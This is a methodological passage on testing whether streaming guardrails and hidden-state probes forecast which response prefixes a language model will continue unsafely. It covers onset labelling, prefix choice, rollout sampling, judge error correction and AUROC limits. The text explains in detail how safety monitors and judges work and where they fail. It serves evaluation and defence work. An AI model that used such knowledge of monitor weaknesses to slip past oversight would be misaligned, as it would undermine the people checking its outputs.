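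The samples are still useful for a rollout test if one ignores the benchmark's own scoring. Tiers 3 and 5 supply long stretches of safe text. Tier 1 adds a refusal to a prompt that also has a harmful response, which gives prefixes for the same prompt with very different chances of turning unsafe. This helps address the fact that some prompts are riskier than others, a problem that needs its own test.

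### Tokens, sentences and characters

Labeling every token would seem to mark the onset most precisely. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labeled FineHarm this way, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with responses. They first tried comparing each token's probability under an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of the same model, and separately tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. When they inspected the results by hand, neither method gave reasonable labels.

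Their final method has a language model label whole sentences, then marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. Words such as "with" and "the" always count as benign. If "The sister quietly opens the cupboard and takes out the murder weapon" were labeled harmful, "sister", "opens" and "cupboard" would all be harmful tokens. The first harmful token is therefore the first noun, verb or adjective in the first harmful sentence, so the token labels show where the harm starts no more precisely than sentence labels would.

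The *SingProbe Technical Report* says that a manual inspection found substantial noise in these token labels, but it doesn't give an error rate. It also argues that a single token often has no stable label, because harm usually arises from a combination of words in context.

FineHarm's sentence labels seem to be noisy too. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 responses labelled benign and kept only those in which the language model found no harmful sentence. The final dataset has 16,245 benign responses. If this filter accounts for the whole loss, the sentence labels contradicted the response label in 45% of cases. Some of the removed responses may have contained harm. But the remaining benign responses average about ten sentences, and at that length a false-alarm rate of 6% per sentence would explain the loss.

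Human annotators marked the sentence where each of the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses becomes unsafe, but these responses supply few safe prefixes. The marked sentence is usually the first, so only about 73 responses have even one complete safe sentence before it. Kavumba and colleagues timed alarms against the end of the marked sentence because it usually begins with neutral words. Someone collecting safe prefixes should instead cut at its start, because the harm could begin anywhere inside it.

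*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) defines the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. HaloGuard 2.0 is a streaming guardrail that reads text, and the onsets in its training data come from two sources. In the main dataset, a judge model quoted the first unsafe passage word for word, and a program located the quotation in the response. If two judges disagreed about a response, it received no onset and did not count in training. For a second, corrective dataset, models generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so the onset is where the continuation begins.

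Constructing the onset removes the need to search for it, but the opening still has to be safe. If the model that writes the opening includes a harmful detail, the recorded onset is too late. Lenin and colleagues had an independent judge check the response labels, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Construction does solve the shortage of safe prefixes. Only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the main dataset (2.2%) have any safe text before the harm, compared with 51.2% in the corrective dataset.

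Sentence boundaries are precise enough for a rollout test if people check them. Locating the onset more exactly would mainly help with prefixes that stop mid-sentence. These are worth collecting because much can still be undecided at that point. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

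Whatever the unit, the annotator and the judge of the completed responses need the same written policy. Suppose a user asks for a bomb recipe and the response begins "Sure, here is the recipe". One policy might count the response as safe until the first instruction appears, while another might count the promise itself as a violation. Either policy works, but if the annotator follows the first and the judge follows the second, every rollout from this prefix counts as unsafe, even those that go on to refuse, just as if the prefix had been mislabelled.

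### Choosing the prefixes

An *own prefix* is one that the monitored model wrote, and a *foreign prefix* comes from another model or a dataset. The conditional unsafe rate is well defined for both, since the monitored model writes the continuations. But a foreign prefix can put the model in a position that it would almost never reach by itself. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, its behaviour three sentences into a compliant answer it didn't write is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The hidden states on a foreign prefix may also be unlike those a probe is applied to in ordinary use.

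Prefixes from the model's own responses avoid these problems, but risky ones are rare. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most of the responses that Ling models generated freely were safe, even though the prompts came from three safety benchmarks. If one in 50 of a model's own prefixes has an unsafe-continuation rate above 0.3, a test needs 5,000 prefixes to find 100 such cases. With eight rollouts per prefix, that means judging 40,000 completed responses. SingStreamBench supplies risky prefixes with much less work, but they are foreign to a Ling model because the responses come from public datasets and Qwen, GLM and Kimi models wrote the additions. A sensible test would use both kinds and report the results separately, because a score that ranks foreign prefixes well but the model's own prefixes badly will be of little use on its real output.

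When prefixes come from the tested model's own responses, all the rollouts have to be new if the original endings helped decide which responses went into the test. Suppose someone collects prefixes from responses that turned unsafe, and the true rate of unsafe continuations from these prefixes is 0.05. If the original ending is counted as one of eight rollouts, the expected estimate is $(1 + 7 \times 0.05)/8$, or about 0.17.

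Where a response is cut also affects what the test measures. If every prefix from an unsafe response stops just before the onset, the prefix may already contain "Here are the steps:", and the test covers only forecasts made at that late point. These can be correct but leave little time to act. Cuts further back show how early the score starts to rise.

Safe responses have no onset at which to cut, so their prefixes could end up longer or shorter than those from unsafe responses. A score that only changes with length would then appear to predict the outcome. The simplest fix is to choose the cut positions in advance, for example after 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, and to drop any prefix that extends past the onset. Longer prefixes will still come more often from safe responses, so comparisons should be among prefixes of similar length.

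Several prefixes per prompt are necessary for comparisons that hold the prompt fixed, but they add less information than the same number of prefixes from different prompts. Let $n$ be the number of prefixes, $k$ the number per prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two prefixes of the same prompt. For estimating an average rate, the prefixes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

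independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 1,000 prefixes from 50 prompts are worth about 95, and 1,000 from 250 prompts are worth 400. Four or so per prompt is therefore a reasonable number. They should come from different responses where possible, because two cuts in one response share most of their text.

The list of prefixes and their scores should both be final before anyone samples a continuation. Otherwise, information from the continuations can affect the scores, even though the hidden state a probe reads at a token depends only on the text up to that token. For example, the SingProbe report classifies a completed response by the highest score anywhere in it. If someone used that number as the score of the prefix, the score would depend on the continuation it is supposed to predict. Someone who has already seen the continuations can also choose the layer, the smoothing or the exact token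 that gives the best result.

When an onset is marked by character, it can fall in the middle of a token. Lenin and colleagues label such a token unsafe, so the prefix has to end before that token. Cutting through the middle of a word would also leave the model with a fragment it would rarely have written, which could change how it continues.

### Checking the labels

The most direct check is a second annotator who sees the prompt and the prefix but not the ending, the score or the first annotator's label. Hiding the ending prevents hindsight bias. An annotator who has just read the murderer's name may feel that "in the last scene she" already gives too much away, and would throw out the kind of prefix the test needs. Knowing that a response ended harmlessly may also make an annotator too lenient with its opening. If either annotator calls a prefix unsafe, it is best to drop it before sampling,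 although the test then loses some borderline cases.

When there isn't enough time to check every prefix, the high-scoring ones should be prioritized. If a second annotator reads 300 prefixes chosen at random and finds no unsafe ones, the true share is probably below 1% (the usual 95% bound is about $3/n$). But if the monitor is a good detector, even a 1% share could be concentrated in the top tenth by score and make up 10% of that group. Reading every prefix in the top tenth shows how many are unsafe where it matters. The annotator should get these prefixes mixed with low-scoring ones, so that the order doesn't reveal their scores.

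Another check is to move the cut back by one sentence, or by several tokens if the prefix ends mid-sentence, and repeat the test. This removes the typical annotation error described above, where the harm starts one sentence before the recorded onset. The shorter prefix needs a new score and new rollouts because it has its own conditional unsafe rate. If high scores still go with high rates, these errors cannot fully explain the relationship. If the relationship disappears, the labels may have been wrong, or the score may predict unsafe text only a few words ahead.

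If a careful judge finds nothing harmful in a completed response, there was nothing harmful in its prefix either. One safe rollout is therefore good evidence, independent of the annotators, that the prefix is safe. A prefix whose rollouts all end unsafe lacks this evidence, but it may still be safe and just very risky. Dropping such prefixes would remove the cases in which a high forecast is most clearly right. Instead, another model can write a deliberately safe ending, as in tier 2 of SingStreamBench. The prefix can stay if the judge then calls the whole response safe. Otherwise, the prefix itself is probably unsafe.

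This check only works if the judge marks a response unsafe whenever any part of it is harmful. Some judges might accept a response that includes harmful content and then apologises for it. Before relying on the check, one should test the judge on responses that contain a known harmful passage followed by a refusal.

It also helps to judge the prefix and the continuation separately. A judge that reads both and gives a single verdict will count every rollout from a mislabelled prefix as unsafe, which is where the term $m$ in the formula comes from. Showing the judge only the continuation doesn't work well either, because a continuation like "is the one who killed him" means little without the words before it. It is better to have the judge read everything and quote the first harmful passage, as Lenin and colleagues did to find onsets. If the quotation comes from the prefix, the prefix was not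 safe and should be removed from the test along with all its rollouts.

Judges will sometimes quote the wrong passage, and this error affects risky prefixes more often because more of their rollouts are unsafe. Removing the affected prefixes could therefore hide a real link between the score and unsafe continuations. Reporting the result with and without them shows how much their removal changes it.

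### Alarms before the onset

The difference between a detector and a forecaster also affects how to interpret early alarms. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the timing of three streaming guardrails with human annotations. The paper's own system, also called NExT-Guard, starts from a guard model that normally judges completed responses. It makes the guard's internal signals easier to read with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The system picks the features, usually 32, that are more active in unsafe responses than in safe ones, and raises an alarm when their weighted sum passes a threshold. It needs no labels for individual tokens.

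The other two guardrails, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, did learn from token labels. Li and colleagues trained SCM-7B on FineHarm. Fang and colleagues took 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token counted as the onset. For each guardrail, Fang and colleagues recorded the position of the first alarm as a fraction of the response's length.

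NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed over the response in roughly the same way as the points where humans marked the harm as starting. The two guardrails with token labels raised many more alarms near the beginning, before the marked harm. Fang and colleagues call these alarms premature and attribute them to overfitting on keywords. They support this with examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm too early even when given the response without the prompt.

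The same alarms could be forecasts. If an opening usually leads to harm, an alarm there is early but justified. This reading is more plausible for SCM, because Li and colleagues added a training term meant to make each token's score carry some information about how the response will end. In one of their examples, a response condemns poaching, continues with "However" and then offers a guide to it, and they report that SCM responds to the "However". The word is harmless, but there it is a good reason to expect harmful content. But SCM's token labels mark everything before the first harmful sentence as benign, which makes the forecast reading less plausible. Early alarms from Qwen3Guard-Stream are harder to explain as forecasts, because it was trained on boundary labels that leave little room for forecasting.

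An early alarm can also have less interesting explanations. The guardrail may have a stricter policy than the annotators, who marked only explicit content, or its threshold may be too low. It may also be reacting to the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 typically raised its first alarm 40 tokens before the onset, and traced this to the prompt.

The timing data cannot show whether the score predicts how often continuations turn unsafe, for the same reason as the test on the Qwen Team's responses. All 300 responses contain harm, so every early alarm comes before a harmful passage. Adding safe responses would not be enough, because each opening would still have only one continuation.

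NExT-Guard's good match with the annotators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares distributions across responses rather than the timing within each response. If the harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another, but the alarms come at 80% and 20% respectively, the two distributions agree perfectly even though both alarms are badly timed.

To tell whether an alarm was premature or a forecast, one has to cut the response where the alarm was raised, confirm that the text so far is safe, and have the model continue it many times. If 40 of 50 continuations turn harmful, the alarm was a good forecast. If only two do, and prefixes of the same length that raised no alarm lead to about as many, the alarm was premature.

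## Sampling the continuations and judging them

With the prefixes and their scores fixed, the model finishes each response several times and a judge labels the results. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) used an early version of this design. It cut sentences from web pages in half, used the first halves as prompts, and had five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, write 25 continuations of each. Among non-toxic prompts, 44 to 60% led to at least one toxic continuation, depending on the model. The share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every prompt had the same 2.7% chance of producing a toxic continuation on each attempt, about half of the prompts would produce at least one in 25 attempts.

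### Settings that change the rate

The monitored model should write the continuations with the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings as in ordinary use. The software must pass it the exact tokens of the prefix and leave its turn open, or the model may start a new message instead of continuing the old one. Any guardrail that can stop a response should be off during sampling, because it would cut off continuations that are turning unsafe and make the measured rate too low.

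Changing the temperature can raise or lower the conditional unsafe rate. At temperature $T$, the software replaces the probability $p(w)$ of each token with $p(w)^{1/T}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one leading to a safe ending and the other to an unsafe one, and the unsafe token has a 40% chance at temperature 1. The conditional unsafe rate is then 0.40 at temperature 1, 0.36 at 0.7, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. If the unsafe token had a 60% chance at temperature 1, lowering the temperature would instead raise the rate, which would reach 1 at temperature 0.

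Published results disagree on whether higher temperatures make unsafe responses more common. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled each prompt 100 times per temperature and found that safety failures rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. Larsen found that full compliance with harmful requests was rarest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because the text became less coherent. The rollouts should therefore use the deployed model's temperature, and a model that runs at several temperatures needs a separate test at each.

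Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 92% and the first word of a harmful answer has 8%, this setting removes the harmful answer, and the rate of harmful answers drops from 0.08 to 0.

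If the judge counts a response as unsafe whenever any part of it is harmful, a short length limit lowers the rate, because more text can turn a safe response unsafe but never the reverse. Gehman and colleagues stopped after 20 tokens, which is enough for the film chatbot to name the murderer but too short to reach the harmful part of an answer that starts with a paragraph of background. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual test with a similar design, allowed 512 tokens. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail that reads the model's next-token probabilities instead of its hidden states, also allowed 512.

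Even a 512-token limit will cut off some answers. The simplest remedy is to use the deployed system's own limit and report how many rollouts reach it. If the system has no limit, the number of rollouts cut off in the test still bounds the error. For example, if 12% of rollouts are unsafe and another 10% were still safe when they reached the limit, the unsafe rate for complete responses is between 12% and 22%. The limit should count only new text. A 512-token cap on the whole response would leave 496 tokens after a 16-token prefix but only 384 after a 128-token one, so longer prefixes would look safer.

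Each rollout needs its own random seed. If the software reuses one seed, eight rollouts may be identical and give no more information than one. Sampling at temperature 0 can also produce identical rollouts, but not reliably. Larsen ran two models at temperature 0 with five seeds each. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The responses probably varied because of rounding differences in the graphics processors.

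Counting distinct texts can help detect a seed error, but identical texts should stay in the data. Independent rollouts can produce the same text, especially when the model has a stock refusal. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts are the same refusal, the other 40 are all different, and 10 of those 40 are unsafe. The estimated unsafe rate is 0.10. Removing the duplicates would leave 41 texts and raise the estimate to 0.24.

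### The noise in a few rollouts

If the true unsafe rate is 0.05, eight rollouts will all be safe 66% of the time. Eight safe rollouts are also compatible with rates as high as 0.31 (the one-sided 95% bound, since $0.69^8$ is about 0.05). One unsafe rollout out of eight gives an estimate of 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.53.

Huang and colleagues measured this noise on real rollouts. They took ten-token prefixes written by Qwen3-8B in response to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and used the share of unsafe continuations among 128 rollouts from each prefix as the reference. They compared estimates from smaller samples with this reference. In the table, RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the reference. The rank correlation is 1 if the smaller sample puts the prefixes in the same order as the reference. The last column is the share of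 prefixes that the smaller sample and the reference place on opposite sides of a safe/unsafe threshold.

| Rollouts per prefix | RMSE | Rank correlation | Changed side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.856 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.920 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.960 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.8 |

These errors are somewhat too small, because the reference is itself an estimate and the smaller samples seem to be parts of it. If one draws $R$ rollouts out of the same 128, the expected squared difference from the reference is

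$$v\left(\frac{1}{R} - \frac{1}{128}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single verdict for a fixed prefix, $V(1-V)$, averaged over prefixes. Solving for $v$ gives between 0.083 and 0.092 in all four rows, so the formula fits well. With separate samples, the two fractions would add and the four rows would give very different values of $v$. Against the true rate, the typical error is $\sqrt{v/R}$. With $v = 0.09$, that is 0.106 for 8 rollouts, 0.075 for 16 and 0.038 for 64. The last figure is half as large again as the one in the table.

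Huang and colleagues chose 16 rollouts because doubling the number to 32 reduced the error by only 0.025. This is sensible for producing training targets, where such errors average out. They also average out in a test of a forecast if the claim being tested is about groups of prefixes.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) illustrates the difference between one prompt and many. With one sample per prompt, the measured failure rate of a single prompt can only be 0 or 1, but the average over many prompts is already an informative and unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Broadwater concludes from a similar analysis that shallow sampling substantially underestimates the risk, which is true of the chance of noticing that a particular prompt can fail at all, but not of the average failure rate over prompts.

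### More prefixes or more rollouts

A fixed budget can buy many prefixes with few rollouts each or few prefixes with many. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average rate in a group of $n$ prefixes, each with $R$ rollouts. Let $b$ be the variance of the true rates between prefixes, and $v$ the average variance within a prefix, as above. If the prefixes are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

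$$\frac{1}{n}\left(b + \frac{v}{R}\right).$$

More rollouts reduce only the second term. If a prefix costs $c_p$ to collect and check, and a rollout costs $c_r$ to generate and judge, the total cost is $n(c_p + R\,c_r)$. For a fixed total, the best $R$ is the one that minimises the product

$$\left(b + \frac{v}{R}\right)(c_p + R\,c_r) = b\,c_p + v\,c_r + b\,c_r R + \frac{v\,c_p}{R}.$$

Setting the derivative $b\,c_r - v\,c_p/R^2$ to zero gives

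$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{b}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}.$$

For $v = 0.075$, $b = 0.03$ and prefixes that take 20 times the resources of a rollout, this is about seven. The two variances, $v$ and $b$, always add up to $\bar V(1-\bar V)$, where $\bar V$ is the average rate. The rollout test in the *SingProbe Technical Report* had an overall rate of 0.12, which gives a sum of 0.106, so the total of 0.105 used here is realistic. The split between $v$ and $b$ is an assumption, and a small pilot should measure it first.

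Choices near the optimum work almost as well. The next table shows what a budget equivalent to 28,000 rollouts would allow with these numbers.

| Rollouts per prefix | Prefixes | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,333 | 0.0089 |
| 4 | 1,167 | 0.0065 |
| 7 | 1,037 | 0.0063 |
| 16 | 778 | 0.0067 |
| 128 | 189 | 0.0127 |

Using 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix is nearly as good as using seven, but using 128 doubles the error. If a language model checks the prefixes and each prefix costs only twice as much as a rollout, the best number falls to about two. The best number rises when the prefixes in a group have similar true rates, as they should if the score used to group them predicts well. With $b = 0.01$ and everything else unchanged, it is about 12.

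Claims about a single prefix need far more rollouts, because sampling error can't be averaged out across prefixes. Estimating a rate of 0.3 to within 0.05 takes about 320 rollouts. Showing that a rate is below 0.01 takes about 300, and all of them must be safe. Distinguishing a prefix with a rate of 0.1 from one with a rate of 0.3 takes about 60 rollouts per prefix for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

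Picking out striking cases after sampling is especially risky. Among 1,000 prefixes that all have a true unsafe rate of 0.05, about 57 will show two or more unsafe rollouts out of eight, and about six will show three or more. Reporting those six as prefixes with a rate of at least 0.375 would mistake chance for a high unsafe rate. New rollouts for the selected prefixes would reveal the error.

### What judge errors do to the rate

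More rollouts don't help against a judge that makes systematic errors. A judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly safe responses that it labels unsafe. If the true rate is $V$, the expected observed rate is

$$V_{\text{obs}} = V \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-V)\cdot \text{FPR}.$$

When almost all responses are safe, the false-positive rate matters most. Huang and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models as judges on 1,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, along with CalibEval, a small judge they trained. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to their results.

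| Judge | TPR | FPR | Observed at a true rate of 0.05 | Observed at a true rate of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.490 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.996 | 0.414 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.994 | 0.392 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| CalibEval | 0.944 | 0.058 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 misses almost no unsafe continuations, but it flags so many safe ones that it would measure a true unsafe rate of 0.05 as 0.44. These false positives would also make risky and harmless prefixes look more alike, shrinking an eightfold difference in the true rate to a ratio of about 1.5.

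These error rates measure disagreement with one dataset's labels. Three models from different companies each flagged 39 to 49% of the responses labelled safe in the dataset. The models probably applied a stricter policy than the annotators, perhaps because the instructions left the policy open, since all three are unlikely to have made so many mistakes independently. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would mislabel 41% of harmless responses under a clearly written policy.

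Larsen's data show how much the judge and the policy on what counts as unsafe can together change the unsafe rate. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the same 35,005 responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. If only full compliance counts as unsafe, the unsafe rate is 5.6% using Llama's labels and 8.3% using Haiku's. If partial answers also count, the rates are 13.0% and 19.6%.

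The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses, but much of that agreement is expected because most of the responses were refusals. Two judges who assigned labels at random, each with its actual frequencies, would agree on 71%. High overall agreement can also hide serious disagreement about which responses are unsafe. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the judge from the rollout test, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, also labelled responses that the model Ling-3.0-flash had written freely. On prompts from the WildGuard dataset, it agreed with the majority of three other detectors (one of them SingProbe) on 96.6% of responses. But the reported F1 of 0.59 implies that the judge and the majority agreed a response was unsafe in only about 2.4% of cases and disagreed in 3.4%.

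A judge can also give identical responses different labels. Larsen found that Haiku did this for 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses and 0.4% of such pairs from Llama 3.1 8B, probably in part because it ran at temperature 1.0. Running the judge at temperature 0 and reusing its verdict for identical texts removes most of this noise.

### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

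$$V = \frac{V_{\text{obs}} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening. If CalibEval labels 10.2% of a group's rollouts unsafe, the corrected rate is $(0.102 - 0.058)/(0.944 - 0.058)$, or about 5%.

The correction suits averages over many prefixes, but for a single prefix with no unsafe rollouts it gives a negative rate, −0.065. Raising such values to zero before averaging would bias the average upwards, so it is better to average the observed rates first and then correct that average.

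Estimating a judge's error rates requires human-labelled responses, and the number of these responses limits the precision of the corrected rate. Suppose CalibEval's false-positive rate comes from 100 human-labelled safe responses. At a true rate of 0.05, the corrected rate is uncertain by about ±0.05, however many rollouts there are. With 1,000 such responses, the uncertainty is ±0.016. For a judge with GPT-5's error rates, 100 responses would leave an uncertainty of ±0.16, because the correction divides every error by the difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates.

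For these numbers, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling work gives about nine safe responses for every unsafe one. A random sample of the rollouts comes fairly close to that ratio. The sample shouldn't be limited to responses the judge flagged, since it would then contain none of the safe responses the judge got right. The proportion of unsafe responses can differ between the labelled sample and the full test, as long as the judge makes the same errors in both.

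Forecasting tests are likely to violate this last condition. High-scoring prefixes are often about sensitive topics, and an oversensitive judge may flag their harmless continuations more often. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 0.05 everywhere and the judge catches 95% of unsafe responses. If its false-positive rate is 0.02 among low-scoring prefixes and 0.12 among high-scoring ones, the observed rates are 0.07 and 0.16. The score then appears to forecast unsafe endings, although it predicts only the judge's mistakes. Correcting both groups with one average error rate would not remove the false difference.

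*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an equivalent problem when comparing two language models on exam questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading biology answers by Gemma 3 12B than those by Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between its true- and false-positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

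Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting how much they differ. A forecasting test should instead compare the error rates for prefixes with low and high scores. People should label a random sample of rollouts from each group without seeing the scores. If the judge's error rates are similar, one correction can be used for both groups. With a small sample, however, the measured rates may be similar even if the true rates differ.

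### When to use two judges

A second judge is most useful when the first judge's policy is open to dispute or when there are too few human labels to correct the unsafe rate. It should come from a different developer and, if possible, be trained on different labels. Both judges should label all the rollouts, with results reported separately for each. If the unsafe rate rises with the score under both, the finding doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, even if the two disagree about how high the rate is.

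Keeping only the responses on which both judges agree changes what the test measures. When Larsen did this, the share of prompts with more than one verdict dropped from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that the drop doesn't measure judge error, because the filter can remove real variation in borderline responses and keep errors that both judges make. In a forecasting test, the filter would remove the most borderline continuations, which probably come mainly from the prefixes whose unsafe rates are hardest to predict.

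Counting a response as unsafe only if both judges label it unsafe keeps all the rollouts and reduces false positives. If their errors were independent, CalibEval and Gemini 3 Pro together would have a false-positive rate of $0.058 \times 0.392$, or about 0.023, and would still catch 94% of unsafe responses. Judges tend to make errors on the same texts, so the improvement will be smaller, and people still need to check the combined verdict on a sample. Reviewing disagreements can help find gaps in the written policy, but labels on those disagreements can't replace a random sample for estimating error rates, because they exclude cases where both judges are wrong.

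### A judge that shares its labels with the score

The most misleading judge is one trained on the same labels as the monitor. For example, annotators might mark every mention of a murder weapon as a spoiler, although the film chatbot's policy allows it. A probe trained on these labels gives a high score to a prefix that is likely to lead to a mention of the weapon, and a judge trained on them marks the continuations that mention it as unsafe. The observed rate then rises with the score, so the probe appears to predict spoilers even though the policy allows these continuations. The judge's false-positive rate again rises with the score, but here the shared labels are the cause.

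In *ProbGuard*, Huang and colleagues used CalibEval's verdicts on rollouts both to train the guardrail and to measure its calibration. The training and test prompts were different, so the guardrail could not memorise the results. But it could learn CalibEval's systematic errors, and reproducing them would improve its measured calibration. Competing guardrails had learned other policies, so some of their apparent error may only be disagreement with CalibEval. In a separate test of how well the guardrail stops attacks, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. This avoids the shared labels, but it measures how many attacks succeed and gives little evidence of whether the scores match the rates of unsafe continuations.

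A shared judge is a problem only for some claims. The conditional unsafe rate always depends on some judge, and a company that enforces CalibEval's verdicts may want to know how often CalibEval will label continuations unsafe. The test is valid as it stands for that purpose. Showing that the score predicts harmful text requires labels from another source.

Even a judge from another company may share some of the monitor's errors, because monitors and judges often learn from the same few public datasets, and developers often use the same large language models to clean up the labels. The best check is to have people label a few hundred rollouts from low- and high-scoring prefixes according to the written policy. If the unsafe rate rises with the score about as steeply under their labels as under the judge's, shared errors can't account for much of the rise.

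## Measuring how well the score forecasts the unsafe rate

Each prefix has a score $s$ and an observed unsafe rate $\hat V$, the share of its rollouts that the judge labelled unsafe. Grouped rates, rank correlation and AUROC show whether higher scores go with higher rates. The Brier score and the expected calibration error show how close the score is to the rate. Even a perfect forecast would not get a perfect result on most of these measures, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing the best attainable value.

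For example, suppose half of the prefixes have a true unsafe rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.4, and each has eight rollouts. A perfect forecaster predicts each prefix's true rate.

### Ranking

The simplest check is to sort the prefixes by score, divide them into groups of equal size and compute the average unsafe rate in each. The *SingProbe Technical Report* presents its result by score group. Averaging removes much of the sampling noise and makes the result easy to read, but the contrast between the top and bottom groups depends on how many groups there are. If the true rate rises steadily from 0 at the lowest score to 0.4 at the highest, two groups have rates of 0.10 and 0.30, a threefold difference. With ten groups, the lowest and highest rates are 0.02 and 0.38, a nineteenfold difference in the same data. The number of groups should therefore be fixed in advance. Dividing the score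 scale into intervals of equal width is riskier, because the top interval may hold only a handful of prefixes.

Spearman's rank correlation doesn't require grouping the prefixes. It is the correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the observed rates. It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and is about 0 when they are unrelated. Sampling noise lowers it, so even the perfect forecaster in the example gets only about 0.75. In that example, 19% of the prefixes with a true rate of 0.1 have two or more unsafe rollouts out of eight, and 11% of those with a true rate of 0.4 have none or one.

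The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In a forecasting test, each rollout is a case, positive if unsafe and negative if safe, and is assigned the score of its prefix.

Take one rollout from each of 2,000 prefixes in the example. The 1,000 low-rate prefixes give 100 unsafe and 900 safe rollouts, and the 1,000 high-rate prefixes give 400 unsafe and 600 safe. So 80% of the unsafe rollouts carry the score 0.4, and 60% of the safe ones carry the score 0.1. For a random unsafe rollout and a random safe one, there are three possibilities:

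- The unsafe rollout has the higher score, with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.
- The scores are equal, with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$.
- The unsafe rollout has the lower score, with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

The AUROC is $0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70$.

No other score for these prefixes can do better. Consider two prefixes with rates $V$ and $V'$. The first ends unsafe and the second safe with probability $V(1-V')$, and the reverse happens with probability $V'(1-V)$. The monitor has to rank the two before either rollout exists, and its best choice is to put the prefix with the higher rate on top, as the perfect forecaster always does. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove the general formula

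$$\text{AUROC}^* = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{V(1-V'),\; V'(1-V)\}\right]}{2\bar V(1-\bar V)},$$

where the expectation is over random pairs of prefixes and $\bar V$ is the average rate. In the example the numerator is 0.1125 and the denominator 0.375, which again gives 0.70. Sampling more rollouts per prefix makes the measured AUROC more precise but doesn't raise this ceiling.

The highest AUROC a forecast can reach depends on how the true rates are spread. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores equaled their true risks. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around 50%, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 100%. Halving all the risks lowered these values to 0.61, 0.72 and 0.79. Safe prefixes also mostly have low unsafe rates, so an AUROC of 0.75 in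 a forecasting test may be close to the best possible.

Detection AUROCs are no guide to the AUROC a forecast should reach. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.986 for SingProbe and 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream at telling unsafe responses from safe ones on SingStreamBench. A detector can approach an AUROC of 1 because the finished text largely determines those labels.

The highest possible AUROC also depends on the definition of a positive case. If we count a prefix as positive when at least two of its eight rollouts are unsafe, and compute the AUROC over prefixes instead of rollouts, the same perfect forecaster reaches 0.86. Two papers with different definitions can therefore report very different AUROCs for equally good forecasts.

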